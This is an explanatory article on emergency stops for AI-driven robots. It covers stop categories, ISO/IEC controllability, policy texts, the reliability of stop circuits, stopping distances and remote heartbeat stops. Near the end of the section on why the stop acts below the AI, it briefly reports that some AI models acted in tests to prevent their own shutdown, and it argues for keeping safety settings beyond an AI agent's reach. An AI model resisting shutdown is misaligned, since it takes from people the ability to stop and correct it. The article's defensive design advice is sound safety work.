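# Stopping an AI Robot and Returning It to Normal: Emergency Stops, User Notification and Provider Duties

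## What it means for a robot to be controllable

A robot run by artificial intelligence (AI) is controllable when a person, or another authorised agent outside the robot, can observe its state, change that state and take over control. The best-known means of control is the emergency stop, usually a red button, which factories fitted to their machines long before the machines used AI. Industrial robots mostly work behind fences, among trained staff. Robots now also work in shops, homes and streets, where the people nearby may have no training, the person in charge may be in another city, and software chooses the robot's movements from moment to moment. Besides a working button, stopping such a robot requires that somebody can find the button, that the robot is harmless where it comes to rest, and that somebody afterwards returns it to normal operation.

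Suppose a delivery robot is carrying a restaurant meal along a pavement with no staff beside it. As it turns at a dropped kerb, one wheel rolls onto a pedestrian's foot. Its sensors detect a person too close, and it halts with the wheel still on the foot. The pedestrian can reach the robot but may find no button, or one with no indication of what it does. A remote operator can send commands but may be supervising other robots as well, and the cameras may not show that wheel. The restaurant has a phone number for the delivery company. The pedestrian needs the robot to move a few centimetres in the right direction, then stay put until somebody has worked out why it drove onto the foot. A stop command would not help, because the robot has already stopped.

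### Kinds of stop

Everyday speech has one word, "stop", for several events that engineers keep apart.

| Kind of stop | What triggers it | Condition afterwards | What it takes to move again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal stop | An operator's command, or the end of a task | Powered and ready | A new command |
| Protective stop | The robot's own safety system, for example when a sensor detects a person | Halted, usually still powered | The cause clears; then the robot resumes by itself or waits for a reset, depending on its design |
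| Emergency stop | One deliberate action by a person, which overrides every other command | Halted and latched, with no power to the motors; computers and radio may stay on | A deliberate reset, then a separate command to start |
| Power-off | A main switch, or a disconnected or empty battery | No power to motors, computers or radio | Power, a restart of the software, and checks |

A normal stop might have let the robot roll on to a clear spot before parking, which is usually right but would have been wrong in this case. The protective stop halted the wheel on top of the pedestrian's foot. That stop may also end without warning, because some designs will treat the path as clear and drive on if the foot drops out of the sensor's view. The pedestrian therefore has a reason to press the emergency stop even though the robot isn't moving, since its latch prevents a sudden start while somebody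 pulls the foot free. However, the latch also prevents the remote operator from reversing the robot off the foot until someone resets it.

Switching the power off is the crudest way to stop a robot. It also shuts down the radio and cameras, so the operator can no longer see the scene. On many robots, springs clamp the brakes when the power is cut, so a bystander cannot push the robot away. On robots without such brakes, the wheels may turn freely, which helps on level ground but is dangerous on a slope. An emergency stop has the same effect on the brakes and wheels because it also cuts power to the motors, but it can leave the computers, radio and cameras on. Its stop category, which is the engineering term for how a machine is stopped, determines whether the motors lose power immediately or only after the robot has braked.

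### The people around the robot

The manufacturer designed the robot, or had it designed, and put it on the market under its own name. An integrator may have joined it to other equipment, such as the lift in an apartment block or a larger cargo box. An integrator can impair the stop function without modifying it, because a heavier box, for instance, lengthens the braking distance. The service provider runs the fleet, or supplies the remote operation, software or maintenance that the fleet depends on. The operator is whoever is currently directing or supervising this particular robot. The user is the person or organisation that the robot serves, here the restaurant and the customer waiting for the meal. The pedestrian is a bystander who neither runs nor uses the robot and has not agreed to share the pavement with it.

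One company can have several of these roles. For example, a firm that builds and runs its own delivery robots is both manufacturer and service provider. The bystander is likely to be nearest to the robot when something goes wrong, but knows the least about it and has the least authority over it.

### Observing, changing and taking over

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) describes in general terms what these people need from the machine. It is a technical specification from ISO and IEC, the two main international bodies for voluntary technical standards. It covers automated AI systems of every kind, so its terms need some adapting to fit a robot on a pavement.

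ISO/IEC set two conditions for controllability. The system must represent its states to a controller (an authorised human or another external agent) well enough for the controller to control it. It must also accept and execute the controller's instructions, and executing them must change its state. A control point is any part of the interface where a controller can act, such as a software function, a physical switch or a subsystem that receives signals. The delivery robot's button and radio receiver are both control points.

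ISO/IEC describes a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that implements the AI and another, external to the AI, that provides controllability. This suggests that a robot's stop command should not have to pass through the planning software it is meant to interrupt.

A robot is hard to observe if its states are poorly defined. Each state that designers define should be meaningful for the system's purpose, last long enough for people to test it, be observable by qualified people through means such as logs, and be reachable through defined operations. Suppose a delivery fleet's software uses the single state "waiting" both for a robot stopped at a red light and for one stopped on somebody's foot. Both robots could obey a command, but the operator sees only an ordinary pause and has no reason to check the one that needs attention at once.

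ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Engineers usually use a less strict definition, a condition without unacceptable danger. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a robot that touches nobody but blocks the pavement, so that a wheelchair user has to go into the road, is not in a safe state. Uncertain states count as unsafe too, so a stopped robot is not in a safe state if nobody can tell whether there is a foot under its wheel.

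A system can also be "out of control", an unsafe state in which it cannot receive or execute feasible instructions. ISO/IEC lists interrupted communication and security problems among the causes. This definition fits a motionless machine as well as a runaway one. If the pedestrian cuts the power while the wheel is on the foot, this puts the robot out of control, because it is still doing harm and can no longer receive or execute instructions.

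Someone now has to take control of the robot. The ISO/IEC specification defines transfer of control as a change of controller, in which one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over, possibly with a confirmation. The transfer doesn't move the robot, so the new operator still has to drive it off the pedestrian's foot. Under the specification, the transfer should stay within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, and interrupt the system and the person as little as possible. The specification defines the cost of control as the resources it uses plus its effects on the surroundings. If the operator needs twenty seconds to answer the alert and find the right camera, most of that cost is the effect of the delay on the pedestrian.

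Uncertainty can arise on both sides during the handover. The robot's software may still hold a plan to continue along the route, and the operator may not know whether the last command arrived or whether the pedestrian has pressed the button. ISO/IEC's remedy is to design the transfer to remove, minimise or mitigate this uncertainty. On the pavement, the operator could receive confirmation that automatic driving is off before touching the controls.

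### Halting and returning to normal

In these terms, a halt is one change of state, and the return to normal operation is another, or more often a series of them: making sure people are safe, finding the cause, resetting, restarting and checking. A robot may be able to do one but not the other. A delivery robot with a working stop button but an unstaffed support line will halt reliably, then stay on the pavement for hours because nobody is available to help restart it. A robot with skilled remote operators but no stop button can recover from almost any problem, but only if someone at a distance notices it first.

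Deciding to restart a robot takes more information than deciding to stop it. A pedestrian who knows nothing about robots can sensibly decide to stop one, since in most places an unnecessary stop causes only a few minutes' delay. Exceptions include a robot halfway across a road and one that balances on two legs. Someone deciding whether to restart the robot needs to know whether the foot is clear, whether the wheel and sensors still work, and what caused the turn. The robot's cameras may not provide any of this information.

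They also call for different permissions. ISO/IEC use the term "span of control" for the subset of control points that serves one purpose. A sensible design gives nearly everyone a span that includes the stop, but gives very few people the span that includes reset and driving. The specification's word "authorised" fits bystanders awkwardly, because nobody authorised the pedestrian to do anything. The natural reading is that a manufacturer who puts a stop button on the outside of a street robot has authorised anyone standing next to it to stop it, but not to do anything else.

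### Controllability in robot ethics and policy

The demand that people be able to command robots began in fiction. Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, from the 1940s, require robots to obey human orders unless obedience would harm a human. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019) includes three laws that Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed in 2009 as a realistic alternative. Their third law lets a robot protect its own existence only as long as this provides "smooth transfer of control". This requirement is more useful than obedience, because an order helps only if the robot can accept it and the person giving it can take charge.

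The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017, states that it is essential to guarantee that humans "have control over intelligent machines at all times". It passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* procedure file. An annex includes a model licence for designers, who should integrate "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" consistent with "reasonable design objectives". The resolution was not binding. In it, Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a directive, and the code of conduct for robotics engineers in the same annex was expressly voluntary.

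The kill-switch line specifies little. Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* states the members' purpose more plainly, saying the switches are there "so that robots can be turned off in emergencies". But turning off the delivery robot might leave it locked in place on the foot. The wording doesn't distinguish an emergency stop from a power-off, and the qualification about design objectives lets designers decide how obvious the switch has to be.

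A less famous passage of the same annex better addresses how to return to normal after a stop. There the European Parliament called reversibility "a necessary condition of controllability" and described it as the ability to undo an action or a sequence of actions and get back to the good stage of the work. ISO/IEC's two conditions do not require reversibility, which makes them more defensible. Some harms, such as a broken toe, cannot be undone by a robot, and a robot that has spilled hot soup on someone may still be fully controllable from then on. But the Parliament recognized that people also want a way to get back to where things were going well, which a kill switch does not provide.

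Japan's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017) followed five months later. Drafted by an expert body, the Conference toward AI Network Society, it was a non-binding text for discussion at the G7 and the OECD. The AI systems it covered included robots with AI software. Its one-sentence principle of controllability is that developers "should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems". According to the commentary, developers should test systems in advance, for instance in a laboratory or another closed space. They should also consider whether supervision, including monitoring and warnings, and countermeasures, including shutdown, disconnection from networks and repair, are effective.

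The Japanese draft allows "humans or other trustworthy AI systems" to supervise, and ISO/IEC likewise accept a non-human agent as controller, whereas the European Parliament insisted on humans. The Japanese position looks right for the first second of an emergency on the pavement, because a monitoring program can react faster than anybody in a control room. It is harder to defend for the restart, when somebody has to be accountable for judging that the pedestrian is clear. *Detailed Explanation on Key Points Concerning AI Utilization Principles* (2019), from the Conference toward AI Network Society, which also produced the Japanese draft, addresses those who use AI and lists human intervention as a key point of proper use. In July 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) published a separate guide to evaluating the safety of AI robotics, *AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド* (2026).

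In South Korea, *Seoul PACT* (Kim, 2019) made controllability one of four principles of AI ethics, alongside publicness, accountability and transparency. Kim argued that most existing proposals addressed only developers, so the paper's 38 guidelines cover suppliers and users as well. The national principles of 21 August 2026 also address users, which Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026) treated as the main news. These principles replace guidelines from 2020. According to MLex's *South Korea unveils final draft of national AI ethics principles* (2026), the ministry wanted them to reflect the spread of AI agents and of "physical AI", a term that covers robots.

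*대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), issued by the South Korean government, lists controllability as an item under human-centredness, not as a separate principle. It says that everyone involved with an AI system should define the system's role and try to ensure that people can intervene in its operation where necessary. Suppliers, including those who operate and manage AI products, should prepare means by which a person can check, limit or stop the system. Users should keep clear which tasks are theirs and which are the AI's, and step in when needed. According to the accompanying explanation, people can no longer supervise every process directly, and the type and level of the means may vary with the AI's purpose and its effect on people.

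The South Korean government's principles are also non-binding. They specify who should do what more exactly than the European and earlier Japanese texts, but they have two gaps that matter for a robot on the pavement. First, the controllability item assigns roles to suppliers, users and the state, but does not mention any way for an "affected person" to stop the system. The principles define this as someone whose safety or rights an AI system may affect, which includes a pedestrian. Second, the controllability item does not cover what happens after a stop. Under reliability, the principles ask suppliers to find and correct the cause of abnormal behaviour, but they do not link this task to the decision to restart.

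### Why an emergency stop only supplements safe design

Safety engineers do not consider a robot safe just because it has a good kill switch, though these policy texts could give that impression. Under ISO 12100, the general international standard on machine safety, designers first remove or reduce hazards, then add guards and protective devices against what remains, and then warn people about the rest. The emergency stop is a complementary measure added to these steps, and European machinery law likewise treats it as a back-up to other safeguards.

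The Conference toward AI Network Society drew a related distinction in its safety principle between intrinsic safety, which reduces the source of the danger, such as the kinetic energy of moving parts, and functional safety, which adds control devices that act on the danger, such as automatic braking. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so a 40-kilogram delivery robot carries about 56 joules at 6 kilometres per hour and about 14 at 3 kilometres per hour. The lower speed makes any collision less dangerous, even if no sensor or person detects it in advance.

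An emergency stop works only after a person has noticed the danger, decided to act and reached the control. If this takes a pedestrian two seconds, a robot moving at 6 kilometres per hour travels more than three metres before it begins to brake, and the pedestrian has to catch up with it to press the button. A small child, or somebody already on the ground, may be unable to reach the button. The robot can also keep hurting someone after it stops, for example if its wheel is resting on their foot. A designer who uses the button to justify an otherwise dangerous robot therefore depends on passers-by to notice the danger and react in time.

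Guards and sensors protect against the hazards that designers foresaw, and AI makes hazards harder to foresee. ISO/IEC consider controllability important for systems whose techniques cannot provide full explainability or verifiable behaviour. The less predictable the robot, the more often a person may have to deal with a situation that no sensor was there to detect. This is a strong case for putting an emergency stop on every such robot and keeping it in working order. But it doesn't justify moving the stop higher in the designer's order of measures, because the pedestrian at the dropped kerb is even less able than the designer to predict what the robot will do, and has only a second or two to try.

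## From the stop button to the motors

Pressing a stop button opens a few small electrical contacts. Whether the robot then stops depends on everything between those contacts and the wheels. Suppose a wheeled robot is carrying boxes through a warehouse at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, while an AI model chooses its route and speed. A worker walking beside it sees it heading for a colleague kneeling at a shelf and hits the red button on its side.

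### One press, step by step

The stop button contains two separate sets of contacts, which stay closed while the robot is allowed to move. A small current runs through each set to a safety controller, a simple computer that handles only safety functions (basic machines use a relay instead). Pressing the button forces both sets open, which stops both currents.

Engineers design the circuit so that the robot stops when the current is interrupted, because wires break. A cut cable or a loose plug then halts the robot, and somebody comes to look for the fault. If the button had to send a current to stop the robot, it would look normal but do nothing when a cable was cut.

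The button also locks in its pressed position, so its contacts stay open after the worker lets go, even if the robot's software crashes and restarts. The new edition of the product standard for electrical emergency stop buttons (IEC, 2026) covers only devices with this mechanical latch. The safety controller completes the latch by blocking every start command until someone has deliberately released the button.

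The safety controller sends the stop signal to the drives, the power electronics that feed the motors. A typical robot motor turns only while its drive supplies current in a timed pattern. A function called Safe Torque Off blocks that pattern, so the motor can no longer produce torque. The drive can still have supply voltage, according to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, so a repairer still needs to turn off the main switch before touching the wiring. Safe Torque Off prevents a motor from starting unexpectedly, but it does not brake a moving one. Many robots therefore use a related function, Safe Stop 1, in which the drives brake the wheels before losing the ability to produce torque.

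These functions have their own hardware. The *MiR250 User Guide* (2023), Mobile Industrial Robots' manual for a wheeled transport robot, lists a safety PLC (a programmable controller for safety functions) separately from the robot computer. It also lists a Safe Stop 1 contactor and two Safe Torque Off contactors. A contactor is a heavy switch that a small current holds closed and a spring opens when that current stops.

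If the signal takes a tenth of a second and the wheels brake at 2 metres per second squared, the warehouse robot's whole sequence could run as follows.

| Time after the press | What happens | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Both sets of contacts open and the button locks in | 1.5 m/s |
| 0.1 s | The safety controller has registered the press and the drives start to brake | 1.5 m/s |
| 0.85 s | The wheels stop turning | 0 |
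| 1.1 s | The motors lose torque and springs clamp the holding brakes | 0 |
| Afterwards | The stop stays latched until somebody resets it | 0 |

The computer that runs the AI is not in this table. It receives a message that a stop has occurred so that it can record the event and cancel its plan, but the stop happens whether or not the message arrives.

### What the standards require of an emergency stop

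The general rules come from ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). ISO began a periodic review of the standard in October 2025, and the 2015 text remains in force. It applies to all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. It therefore covers pavement robots as well as factory presses.

ISO 13850 requires the features that distinguish an emergency stop from other stops: a single action triggers it, it overrides other functions, it latches until reset, and resetting it does not itself start the machine. The stop must also be available at all times, in every operating mode. It must not impair other protective functions, such as the standard's examples of releasing trapped people and suppressing fires.

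That exception matters when a robot's wheel is resting on a pedestrian's foot. A design in which the emergency stop locks the wheels and leaves no way to free the foot would be hard to reconcile with it. ISO 13850 allows the stop to trigger other actions, such as reversing or limiting a movement, if they reduce the risk, but gives no rules for them. The manufacturer has to work out when a robot should roll back a few centimetres and when that would do more harm.

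The manufacturer must also design the stop function so that the decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". The worker in the warehouse should not have to wonder whether the boxes will slide off or the robot will roll backwards down a ramp. The stop must end hazardous movement in an appropriate manner, without creating new hazards or requiring further action by anyone. Foreseeing the ramp and the loose boxes is a lot to ask of the designer, but the burden belongs there because the designer has months to think about such hazards, while the worker has only a second.

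The standard also specifies how much of the machinery one button stops, which it calls the span of control. ISO/IEC uses the phrase differently. By default, each button must stop the whole machine, but ISO allows smaller spans where stopping everything would create additional hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. People must then be able to tell, at the button, what it stops. If the warehouse robot carries a mechanical arm, a worker who sees the arm swing will press the nearest red button, so a button that stopped only the wheels could mislead the worker into thinking the arm would stop too.

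Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO 10218, which overrides the general rules where the two differ. The 2025 edition is the first major revision since 2011. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot itself, with separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops. It also covers an interlock to prevent unintended starts and restarts, and an annex explains how to measure stopping time and distance. Part 2 covers complete installations. ANSI reports that a US national standard in line with the new edition appeared on 29 October 2025.

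The normal stop is worth a safety function of its own. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives the example of stopping at the end of a shift, which the robot should do without dropping its load. A good normal stop also gives staff less reason to use the emergency stop as an off switch. Frequent misuse wears out the brakes and teaches people to treat the emergency stop as routine.

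Part 1 of ISO 10218 excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can access, as well as hazards from the movement of robots on mobile platforms. ISO's *Industrial trucks* sets the specific requirements for driverless trucks in warehouses. The rest of this section also uses ISO 10218 for robots outside its scope because it is the most detailed account of how to build a stop, though it does not bind their makers.

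### Choosing between the stop categories

Emergency stops and stop categories are often mistaken for the same thing, according to Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines the categories, and the motor manufacturer JVL reproduces those definitions in a product manual.

| Category | What happens to the motors | Where it suits | Allowed for an emergency stop |
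|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes at once, and the machine coasts or its mechanical brakes stop it | Faults in the drives or the control system; machines that stop quickly without power | Yes |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine to a halt and then lose power | Fast or heavy machines, and loads that could tip or swing | Yes |
| 2 | The motors brake the machine to a halt and keep power to hold it there | Protective stops and short pauses | No |

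Category 0 needs the fewest working parts because the drives only have to stop pushing. However, a wheeled robot can travel a long way before it stops. Suppose the warehouse robot has no mechanical brakes, and only friction slows it, at 0.2 metres per second squared. From 1.5 metres per second, it would coast for 5.6 metres. Going down a ramp with a gradient of one in twenty, it would speed up, because gravity would accelerate it at about 0.5 metres per second squared, more than friction would slow it.

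Mechanical brakes solve that problem, but springs that clamp at full force can skid the wheels or throw a tall load forward. A Category 1 stop lets the drives slow the robot smoothly first, but it requires working drives and enough time before the power is cut. One ABB industrial controller brakes with its motors and cuts the power after about one second, according to the manual excerpt in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*. That delay would suit the warehouse robot when empty, since it needs only 0.75 seconds to stop from full speed. The delay is too short if a heavy load limits braking to 1 metre per second squared, because the robot is still moving at 0.5 metres per second when the power is cut and the holding brakes have to stop it.

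JVL also notes that IEC 60204-1 requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, and that the manufacturer chooses between them through a risk assessment of the machine. That choice is much harder for legged robots, because they fall over when they lose power.

Manufacturers describe category 2 differently. *Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, says category 2 may be used only for changes of operating mode, not for shutdown in the event of danger. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, last updated in May 2026, lists category 2 for the protective stop of its arms. wenglor's rule is right for emergency stops but too narrow for stops in general. Universal Robots' safety system keeps monitoring the arm after it halts, which is called monitored standstill. An exceeded safety limit or a fault triggers a category 1 or 0 stop. Keeping the power on lets the arm hold its position and resume quickly.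 Without the monitoring, a drive fault could make the arm move again next to the person it had stopped for.

### How reliable the stop has to be

A broken stop button, unlike a broken motor, goes unnoticed until someone presses it. This is a dangerous failure, meaning one that prevents a safety function from operating when needed or makes it less likely to operate. BSI (2023) explains the term in its account of ISO 13849-1, the main standard for the safety-related parts of control systems. A typical example is a contactor whose contacts have welded together. When the current holding it closed is cut, the spring cannot pull the contacts apart, so the motor stays connected to its power supply.

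The usual defence is duplication. The warehouse robot has two sets of contacts in its button, two wires, two inputs on the safety controller and two ways to remove torque from the motors. If one contactor welds shut, the other can still remove the torque. But duplication alone only postpones the problem, because the robot keeps working normally with one failed channel until the other fails too.

The second part of the defence is therefore self-checking. When the worker presses the button, both currents should stop almost together. If one continues, the safety controller still stops the robot, then prevents a restart until someone repairs the fault. Many controllers also interrupt each current for a few thousandths of a second, too briefly to affect the motors, and check that the interruption appears only on the right wire. This test detects two wires that are touching because their insulation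 has worn through. Contactors can have a small extra contact that shows whether the main contacts have opened.

ISO 13849-1 sorts these designs into architecture categories B, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are unrelated to stop categories 0, 1 and 2. In category 3, which Universal Robots uses, two channels monitor each other and no single fault can disable the safety function. The same stop can therefore be "category 1" in how it brakes and "category 3" in how its circuits are built, so a buyer reading a data sheet needs to know which kind of category a number refers to.

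The design achieves a performance level from a (lowest) to e (highest), and each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per hour. Excerpts from IDEC and Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* give the two ends of the scale. The table below lists all the bands, with the equivalent years of continuous operation in the right-hand column.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure |
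|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Engineers long called the middle column the "probability of dangerous failure per hour". The 2023 edition of the standard calls it the average frequency, and DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, says the change has no technical effect. Another family of standards uses safety integrity levels (SIL) instead of performance levels. SIL 1 roughly matches performance levels b and c, and SIL 2 matches level d.

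A simplified calculation shows how much the self-checking contributes. If each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, a rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour, a single channel reaches only level a. With two independent channels and a check every T hours, protection is lost only if the second channel fails before a check detects the first failure. This happens at a rate of about λ²T, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour with a daily check, which looks better than level e.

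But some causes, such as water in the button housing, disable both channels at once. If these account for 2% of failures, they add 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which puts the total in level d. Checking every minute would barely lower the total. If nobody checks for a year, however, λ²T rises to about 9 × 10⁻⁷, and the rating drops to level c. The real standard sets further conditions for each level, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), technical report 13849-3, gives more exact formulas for one and two channels, with and without self-checking.

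For industrial robot installations, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sets default levels, which IBF Solutions lists as level c or SIL 1 for the emergency stop and level d or SIL 2 for the protective stop. The designer may depart from a default after a more comprehensive risk assessment. Earlier editions required level d with a two-channel category 3 design for all safety functions.

The emergency stop button is allowed to be less reliable than the protective stop's sensor because people depend on the protective stop every time they walk up to the robot, perhaps hundreds of times a day, while the emergency stop is for the rare case when something else has already gone wrong. That reasoning is sound in a factory with good sensors and trained staff, but it is weaker for an AI-driven robot among the public, where things may go wrong more often. Level d for both stops is a more sensible target there,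 and Universal Robots already provides it on its arms.

The number of failures to expect also grows with the size of the fleet. A thousand robots running around the clock accumulate nearly 8.8 million hours a year. They would have about nine dangerous failures of the stop function a year at the weak end of level d, and about 26 at the weak end of level c. Most would hurt nobody, because a failure can cause harm only if someone needs the button before a check or repair finds the fault. A provider with a thousand robots should still expect to find failed stop functions, and should be suspicious if it finds none.

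Manufacturers of very light robots have an easier task. ISO 10218-1 now divides robots into Class I and Class II by mass, maximum force and maximum speed, as IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) explains. Class I is for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, and level b is usually enough for their safety functions.

It is less certain whether everyone else will keep two channels. In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft, two safety specialists at the automation company pointed out that the draft accepted SIL 2 with a failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour as an alternative to the two-channel design. They asked whether single-channel safety systems would follow. A single channel can meet that limit if its parts are good enough and check themselves well. But the calculated rate is only as reliable as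 the failure data behind it, and a second channel also protects against failures left out of the calculation.

### How far the robot travels before it stops

A perfectly reliable stop still takes distance. If the robot moves at speed v, the person needs a time t_person to notice the danger and press, the signal needs t_signal to reach the brakes, and the brakes then slow the robot at a constant rate a, the distance from the first sign of danger to standstill is

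d = v(t_person + t_signal) + v²/2a

The first term is the distance at full speed, before any braking. The second is the braking distance. For the warehouse robot, v is 1.5 metres per second and a is 2 metres per second squared. Allow one second for the worker, which is quick for someone who was not expecting trouble, and 0.1 seconds for the signal. Then

d = 1.5 × 1.1 + 1.5²/4 = 1.65 + 0.56 ≈ 2.2 metres

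The robot covers 1.5 of those 2.2 metres while the worker is still reacting. The signal delay adds 15 centimetres and braking adds 56. The next table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

| Change | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 m |
| Brakes twice as strong | 1.9 m |
| Worker takes two seconds instead of one | 3.7 m |
| Speed halved to 0.75 m/s | 1.0 m |
| A sensor triggers the stop, with no human delay | 0.7 m |

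Better brakes shorten the stopping distance only a little, while lowering the speed shortens it a great deal, because the reaction distance is proportional to speed and the braking distance to the square of speed. In the last row, a sensor triggers the stop without waiting for a person to react, which cuts the distance by two thirds. This is why designers put a sensor ahead of the button. The row assumes that the sensor adds no delay to the 0.1 seconds.

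Suppose the kneeling colleague is two metres from the robot when the worker first sees the danger. Even if the worker presses the stop button, the robot will hit the colleague at about 0.9 metres per second. Without the press, it would hit at 1.5 metres per second, with more than two and a half times the energy. Pressing the button is therefore well worth doing, but a risk assessment that assumes it would prevent this collision is wrong.

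The formula is also optimistic. It assumes that the floor is level and dry, that the load is no heavier than planned, and that a remote stop has no radio delay. Most importantly, it assumes that the person knows what to do. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts that when a robot arm crushed the maintenance worker Kenji Urada in a Japanese factory in 1981, his colleagues did not know how to turn it off, though opening the safety fence would have cut its power. They had to wait for someone who could shut the robot down. In the formula, t_person would include the time it took to find that person, a delay that no brake could have offset.

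An emergency stop is most useful against dangers that develop slowly or continue after the first contact, such as a robot that keeps pushing a shelf or an arm that keeps repeating a bad movement. Protection against a sudden lunge from two metres away has to come from low speed, soft surfaces and sensors.

### Why the stop acts below the AI

The robot's AI could in principle receive the stop signal as another input alongside its camera images, but the timing alone is a reason against this design. Some early prototypes surely work this way, since it takes one line of software and no extra hardware.

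Many robots now use a learned controller, a neural network trained to turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. Running a large network takes time, so the controller often issues actions in batches, and the motors carry out one batch while the network computes the next. A batch of 50 actions, carried out at 50 per second, sets the robot's motion for one second. In that time, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 1.5 metres based on images taken before the batch began.

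If the press reached only the network, the robot could finish its current batch before responding. In the worst case this adds a second to t_signal, and the stopping distance grows from 2.2 to 3.7 metres. Developers can shorten the delay by replacing batches early. They can also have the software empty the queue as soon as a stop arrives, which is a good idea anyway. But the delay then depends on a busy general-purpose computer, which may be slow just when the scene in front of the robot is confusing. A lower layer that cuts off the motors doesn't have to wait for the batch or the computer.

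Reliability is a further reason. The figures in the performance level table rest on known failure rates of parts and on logic simple enough to check completely. A neural network can run on flawless hardware and still produce the wrong movement for an image unlike those in its training data. Its reliability is also hard to establish by testing. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in a million hours, a developer needs about three million hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years on one robot. A large fleet could collect those hours, but strictly speaking the count would restart with each new version of the network.

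The robot can still use a learned controller, but its maker should be able to prove that the robot will stop without having to prove that the controller is reliable. In an arrangement that engineers sometimes call runtime assurance, a complicated controller proposes movements and a simple, verifiable one limits or ends them.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 fits this approach, although it was not designed around it. No clause heading in ISO 10218-1 mentions machine learning. The revision spells out the safety functions, and Universal Robots counts 15 of them, up from four. They include monitoring of speed limits, limits on stopping time and stopping distance, and monitored standstill. All of them concern the robot's actual movement, so they apply in the same way whether that movement comes from a programmer, a joystick or a neural network.

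### What a separate safety controller can and cannot guarantee

Within its limits, a separate controller can reliably keep the robot below a set speed, keep an arm out of a forbidden space, and remove torque when somebody presses the button. It can also limit the robot's stopping distance in advance by capping its speed. If the warehouse robot must always be able to halt within half a metre of a stop signal, the formula without the human term gives a maximum speed of about 1.2 metres per second. The safety controller can enforce that limit even if the AI commands 1.5.

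These guarantees hold only if the measurements and settings are correct. If a wheel slips on a wet floor, its sensor gives the wrong speed for the robot. A robot carrying twice the planned load needs more distance to stop. According to Universal Robots, this is why the new edition treats the load's mass and centre of gravity as safety parameters.

The safety settings need protection from the AI as well. If the planning software can write to the safety controller's memory, a software error or an intruder who has taken over the planning computer can raise the speed limit. ISO 10218-1 now has a cybersecurity clause which, according to Universal Robots, requires manufacturers to assess the threats and, where an attack could endanger people, to prevent unauthorised access to hardware, software and configuration data. The clause is aimed at human attackers, but the same barrier is useful against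 an AI agent that has permission to adjust the robot's other settings, and there is no good reason to give an agent access to the safety settings.

A safety controller also cannot assess whether a movement is harmful in context. It can limit an arm's speed and force, but the arm can still pour boiling water over somebody within those limits. It can stop the warehouse robot when a scanner detects a leg, but not when the colleague is lying below the scanner's range. It also cannot determine whether a particular place is safe to stop in, such as a fire exit or on top of somebody's foot. Handling these cases requires good behaviour from the AI, more sensors or a person watching. There is currently no performance level for the AI's behaviour.

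An emergency stop can leave part of the interrupted plan in the queue. If someone presses the button after 20 of the 50 actions, 30 remain, enough for 0.6 seconds of motion. These actions were planned for a scene that has since changed, with people now standing around the robot. Under ISO 13850, resetting the stop must not start the robot, but a proper start command could still run the old actions if they remain in the queue. The planning software needs to delete them, and the safety controller can help by limiting the robot to a low speed after every restart.

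The separation can be less complete than it looks on a diagram. To save money and weight, a manufacturer may run the AI and the safety functions on the same chip or power them from the same supply. This is acceptable if a failure of the shared part stops the robot, as when a loss of power lets springs clamp the brakes, but dangerous if the failure could disable the stop while the motors keep running.

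Another reason to keep them apart is that some AI models have acted in tests to prevent their own shutdown. Whatever the explanation, a stop must not depend on the model. A manufacturer can check this by making the planning computer command full speed, or freezing it in the middle of a batch, then pressing the button and measuring the stopping distance. The distance should be the same as in normal operation.

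## Stopping a robot from a distance

Suppose a supervisor in a control room sees through the warehouse robot's camera that it is heading for a ladder, and clicks "stop". If the robot has just driven behind a steel rack and lost its Wi-Fi connection, no stop message can reach it until the connection returns, and it keeps going. The supervisor may not notice, because a frozen picture of an aisle looks much like a live one.

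A remote stop therefore has to work even if no "stop" message arrives. The control station sends the robot a short radio message, called a heartbeat, many times a second, and the robot stops if the heartbeats stop arriving, just as it would if the current in a wired stop button were cut. A flat battery, a crashed computer or a steel rack blocking the signal then has the same effect as pressing the button, after a short delay.

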